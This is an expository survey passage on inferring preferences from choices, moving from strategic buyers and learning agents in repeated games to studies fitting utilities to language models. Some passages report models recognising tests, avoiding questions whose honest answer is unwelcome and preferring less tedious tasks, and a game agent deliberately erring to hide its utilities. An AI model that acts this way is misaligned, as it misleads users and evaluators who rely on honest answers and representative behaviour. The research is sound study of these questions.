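Outside the laboratory, an agent may care how the observer will use what it learns. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, give the example of an advertiser that buys space from the same website thousands of times a day. If the advertiser refuses prices it would be happy to pay, the seller's algorithm learns to charge less.

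How much revenue a seller can lose depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent discounts the future by a factor of γ per round, and let T_γ = 1/(1 − γ). Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed prove that any seller can lose revenue of at least order T_γ. If the agent doesn't discount the future, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, make lying unprofitable by waiting before they use an answer. Everything that happens more than D rounds from now is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to an agent whose utility per round is at most 1. If the observer waits

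D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε)

rounds, the agent won't give up more than ε now to influence what follows. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, that is 53 rounds.

The agent may still lie when the price is within ε of its value, so the binary search needs a margin. The seller sets ε to a quarter of the interval's length and keeps three quarters of the interval after each answer, instead of half. Narrowing a value to 1/1024 then takes 25 questions instead of ten. With γ = 0.9, the waits add about 1,800 rounds, during which the seller charges slightly less than the lowest value still possible. The revenue lost over T rounds is of order log T + T_γ log T_γ.

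### Agents who are still learning

An agent may also be learning how to act. Researchers model this as a repeated Stackelberg game, in which the observer picks a strategy and the agent responds. The observer wants the strategy that leads to the best response for itself, so it has to learn about the agent's utilities.

A common assumption is that the agent is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss compared with its best single action in hindsight shrinks to zero. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that this assumption isn't enough to guarantee that an observer can learn the agent's utilities. The paper constructs two possible sets of utilities for the agent. For any strategy the observer uses, there is a no-regret agent with one of these two sets whose responses make the observer lose a constant amount per round. Such an agent can make enough deliberate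 mistakes to hide its utilities and still be no-regret.

Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, assume more about how the agent learns. Their agent is "mean-based", meaning it responds almost optimally to the observer's average play so far. To ask a new question, the observer must therefore change that average. Suppose the observer has played left in 900 of 1,000 rounds and wants to see how the agent responds to an even split. It has to play right 800 times in a row, and then left 7,200 times to get back to 90% left. Each round trip makes the history nine times as long, so ten trips would take trillions of rounds. A binary search for a single threshold is still practical, because each change in the average is about half as large as the last.

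Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore search only nearby. They look for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, a strategy that the observer can't improve by more than εδ with any change of size δ or less. The observer improves its average within the region where the agent's response stays the same. When the response changes, it locates the boundary and checks whether a neighbouring region is better. With m actions for the observer and n for the agent, the number of rounds is at most

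a polynomial in m, n, 1/R and log(1/σ), times e^(1/(εδ)),

up to constants.

R and σ come from the three assumptions. Every region must contain a strategy that uses each of the observer's actions with probability at least R. The boundaries must also be well separated, as measured by σ. This separation is very likely if the agent's utilities contain some random noise. No two of the agent's actions can have nearly the same pattern of utilities.

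The exponential term is 55 when ε and δ are both 0.5, but about 10⁴³ when both are 0.1. The term is exponential because the agent has a long memory. Round t moves the average by at most about 1/t, so T rounds move it by at most about log T, and the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with how far the average has to move. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, in large enough games, some exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. Even when the search succeeds, the observer learns only the boundaries it came across, not the agent's whole utility function.

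An observer who can pay the agent can learn much more. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the observer starts by paying the same amount for every action. After each round, it lowers the payments for the actions the agent used and raises the others, keeping the total fixed. If two actions have utilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average payments approach 0.8 and 1.2, which makes both actions worth 1.5. The observer can then work out the difference in utility from the difference in payments.

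This works for any no-regret agent. If the agent's regret after T rounds is at most C√T, learning the utilities of m actions to within ε, up to an added constant, takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds. With two actions, C = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 4,800 rounds times an unknown constant. Binary search over the payments can fail because past payments still affect the agent's behaviour, and because an agent that has already done much better than its best single action can act arbitrarily for many rounds and remain no-regret.

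### Tastes that the menus change

The agents discussed so far have fixed preferences, even if they hide them. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022), the preferences depend on what the agent has chosen before. In each round the observer shows k of n items, and the agent picks one with probability proportional to its score. This is Luce's formula, except that the scores depend on each item's share of the agent's past choices.

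Suppose an item's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of the listener's past choices. If 40% of those choices were jazz and 10% were talk shows, the scores are 0.46 and 0.19, so the listener picks jazz over a talk show 71% of the time. An observer who fits a logit with fixed utilities would conclude that jazz is worth 0.88 noise units more than a talk show. If earlier menus had led the same listener to choose 40% talk shows and 10% jazz, the observer would conclude the opposite. Both estimates would reflect past menus, and would become wrong as new menus changed the listener's history.

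The rule that turns a history into scores stays fixed, and the observer can sometimes learn it. But as with the mean-based agent, moving between very different histories takes too long. If learning the rule requires visiting m histories that all differ from one another by at least g in both directions, it takes on the order of (1 + g)^m rounds, which is more than 600 million for m = 50 and g = 0.5.

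Agarwal and Brown therefore consider rules that are "locally learnable", meaning that the scores near one history determine the scores everywhere. In the jazz example the score is a straight line, so the scores at two nearby histories determine it. Polynomials of limited degree also qualify, but a rule with sudden bends may not, because a bend far from the observed histories may not affect the scores near them. The observer first chooses menus that make the agent's past choices nearly even across items. It then shifts the mix slightly, repeats menus to estimate the scores, and fits the rule to those estimates.

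After that, the observer picks menus to maximise its own reward, such as advertising revenue. Its regret is measured against the best mix of choices that it could bring about whatever the agent's history. Over T rounds, this regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, if every score is at least k²/n on a scale from 0 to 1. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000. No method can guarantee that the average amount by which it falls short of the best fixed way of choosing menus shrinks to zero, because matching that benchmark may require an early commitment that the observer can't undo.

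This regret measures the observer's lost reward, not the agent's lost utility. It isn't clear how to define the agent's loss when its tastes change. A recommendation may be poor by the listener's initial tastes but good by the tastes it helped create. The rule for the scores doesn't determine which tastes should count.

In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), Agarwal and Brown study an agent whose memory fades. If it fades slowly enough, the rule no longer has to be locally learnable, only smooth. If scores also rise roughly in proportion to familiarity, the observer can compete with nearly every possible mix of choices, because it can make the agent like almost any item by getting the agent to choose that item often enough.

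## Language models as the agents observed, from 2025

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can answer thousands of questions at little cost. If each question starts a new conversation, the model has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't repeat them from memory, as people may, or lie now to get better questions later. It may still recognise a test. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models make about 50,000 choices and work on the tasks they chose, for around $800 in total. With queries this cheap, the harder problem is finding out whether the answers predict anything else the model does.

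### A utility for each of 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They used the following procedure on 23 models.

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. It must answer with one letter. Repeat the question, usually ten times, then swap the order and ask again.
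2. Begin with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often.
3. Fit a random utility model of Thurstone's kind, which gives each outcome an average utility and its own amount of noise.
4. Pick new pairs whose average utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. Ask about these, fit the model again, and repeat.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) adapts this procedure to another list of 500 items and uses 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the 124,750 possible pairs. By the counting argument, sorting 500 items takes at least 3,768 yes-or-no answers even if the agent never errs, so the procedure uses a little over three times the minimum.

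Mazeika and colleagues then drew sets of three outcomes at random and checked whether the model's choices among them formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin tosses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted choices within pairs left out of the fit, more accurately for larger models. This test covers only new pairs of outcomes already in the fit. Each outcome has a separate utility, so unlike a linear utility, the fit can't predict choices about an outcome it doesn't include.

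Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. They fitted the curve a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then found the numbers of people at which two countries' curves were equal. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to error. If a is 0.5, an error of 0.5 in one country's utility changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7.

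### The order of the options

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by answering "A" in both orders. They averaged over the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and found that the utilities fit much better as a result.

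A model that slightly prefers the car but has a stronger bias towards the first option would give the same answers. Averaging them would record a tie despite the small preference. An observer who can see the model's probabilities can still detect that preference.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and picks a token with probability proportional to e^(logit/τ), where τ is the temperature. As Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, this is the logit model of choice, where the scores are utilities and the temperature sets the size of the noise. If the answer is a single token, an observer who can read the logits can calculate the exact odds of "A" against "B" from one run. An observer who sees only the answers would need about 2,100 runs to estimate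 the logarithm of 3-to-1 odds with a standard error of 0.05.

The scores for one prompt always fit some utility function, so they are evidence of stable preferences only if they agree across prompts. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. They read the scores of seven models directly and relied mainly on repeated answers from the other five. They calculated six indices of consistency, each equal to 1 for a perfectly consistent agent.

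| Index | Requirement | Range over the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the listed labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical options are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | An option with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three options don't run in a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradual changes to an option lead through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
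| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third option doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

All the indices except completeness and reflexivity use corrections that cancel the effect of position. When offered identical investments, several models almost always picked the same label. This does no harm when the options are identical, but it can also decide the choice when a model values them almost equally.

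The low scores for independence are a bigger problem for measuring utility. If the third option had the same effect on every menu, a score of 0.122 would mean that this option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. These models rank investments consistently, but the odds of their choosing one over another are a poor measure of how much they prefer it.

All twelve models avoided risk, to different degrees. The fitted utilities imply that the least risk-averse model would choose an investment with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30% over one with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and that the most risk-averse model would make the opposite choice. Buchanan and Foster also retrained one model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both targets.

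### The wording of the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar utilities when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation or labels, or put the questions after long passages about software. Those changes don't affect what the options mean, but *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports large effects from changes to the situation. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised that rate by 248%.

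A treat may be a good reason to buy the premium product, so this needn't be inconsistent. But a utility function fitted to products alone will give wrong predictions when the occasion changes.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions and several concrete cases for each, then measured how much a model's probability of following a principle changed between the general question and the concrete cases. The average change was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions.

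In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to spare five, but would not swerve into two to spare five. Gu and colleagues count this refusal as a departure from the principle, but a linear utility fits all three answers if causing a death counts between 2.5 and 5 times as much as failing to prevent one.

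In an example that is harder to explain away, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner for "Peter" but the richer one for "Kate", who had the same looks and income. It justified its choice for Kate by compatibility and didn't mention gender. But the general question was about what people usually prioritise, so the answers are clearer evidence of a stereotype than of the model violating a principle.

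### One ranking or several

Random utility models with independent, identically distributed errors predict that if an agent picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it will pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This is a stricter condition than having no circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested it on seven language models. The models compared jokes by funniness, cities by population and isotopes by half-life, and chose whom a runaway car should hit. Nearly every combination of model and task violated the prediction by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order of the options at a time.

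A model might have several rankings and switch between them from one choice to the next. Suppose it is equally likely to use A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B. Each ranking is consistent, but the model will pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. In most cases these predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and half-lives.

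Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three rankings. Two placed Denver third among the 50 cities and the most common one placed it 41st, which reflects confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also note that errors correlated between items could look like separate rankings.

These violations are compatible with the low rate of circles that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, violates the stricter prediction without its majority choices forming a circle. The results also depend on the items being compared. Many choices are easy when the list includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike, and easy choices fit almost any sensible ranking.

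### Tasks that the models carry out

Wang and colleagues object that Gu and colleagues' concrete cases are still hypothetical. In their own experiments, a model names its choice on the first line and then does the task.

In the first experiment, models chose between a list of items and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and some were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same amount of writing, models chose the shorter list more often when the task was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call this an aversion to tedium. However, all the tedious tasks and none of the creative ones had answers that could be wrong, so a preference for avoiding mistakes might produce the same choices.

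In the second experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions and chose which question in each pair to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions, which the researchers produced by having a model work backwards from what models write when they are free to choose a topic. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to the others. Style may partly explain this, since a model wrote the leisure questions and the same twenty models preferred well-written questions.

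The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features equal, such a question scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would pick it over one at the reference level about 14% of the time.

In the third experiment, the models chose between tasks from different industries and began the work. They tended to prefer professional and technical services to real estate. They agreed less with one another about these tasks than about the Quora questions.

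More capable models had fewer circles in their choices of questions. The correlation between capability and the rate of circles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one position. For the industry tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If fitted utilities describe a model's preferences, the model might work harder to bring about outcomes with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

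The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each model and domain, one version of the prompt promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the promise.

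The next table shows the results of this comparison and three others that used the same tasks and judges. A rate of 50% means no difference.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often the judges preferred its text |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
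| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The high-utility outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. With 8,400 pairs of texts, the 95% confidence interval for the high-utility outcome is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small.

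In three of the domains, every outcome saves lives, so a model might have worked hard for both outcomes because both were good. But the models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 people than for a competition that promised nothing. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but harmful outcomes still made their writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so a trained rule could explain the effect without any fitted utility.

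### From questionnaires to games

A fitted utility can also fail to predict behaviour because the observer has the wrong planner, the rule that turns preferences into actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and planner together. In one of its three games, two players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. If each token returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, contributing looks generous, because the contributor loses 0.6 per token. But if the partner copies the model's last move, the partner's matching token returns 0.8 to the model in the next round, so a selfish model that plans ahead would contribute too.

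The utility function has weights for the language model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The planner has five adjustable features: random error, impatience, a chance of looking only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat moves, and occasional random lapses. The language model is told the partner's rule, so its beliefs about the partner don't have to be estimated.

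They fitted this model to three language models in three games, and separately to choices from 15 questionnaires about sharing money and paying for environmental benefits. Preferences inferred from the questionnaires didn't consistently predict play in the games, but a model fitted to one game helped predict play in the others.

This suggests that the games reveal something that carries over. But in most trials Abels and colleagues told the language model to act as a character with given priorities, so some of the carry-over may come from the model following the same instruction. The games also resemble one another more than they resemble the questionnaires.

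### A consistent ranking or a goal

The best evidence that fitted utilities describe goals comes from tests that don't use two-option choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, which worked better in larger models. An earlier study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman summarise, found that models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and in which requests they refused. If an AI system chooses its own tasks, the preferences Wang and colleagues measured affect what work gets done, whatever causes those preferences.

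On this view, the null result about incentives covers only one kind of behaviour. A conscientious writer might do equally good work whatever the prize. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that goals could appear in other settings.

One argument that a model's choices reveal only a ranking is that the same method works for questions that have nothing to do with wanting. Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking described how Gemma 4 31B compares cities by population, but this doesn't mean that it wants cities to be large. A model trained on human writing could likewise judge which of two outcomes people would call better. Those judgements could be consistent across languages, apply to open questions and be readable from the model's internal activity, even if they didn't motivate it to do anything.

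This reading explains more of the evidence about hypothetical outcomes, including the failure of the incentives and the weak link between questionnaires and games. It fits Wang and colleagues' results less well, because in their experiments the model's choice determines what it does next. But they didn't test whether a model would give up something else to get the task it prefers.
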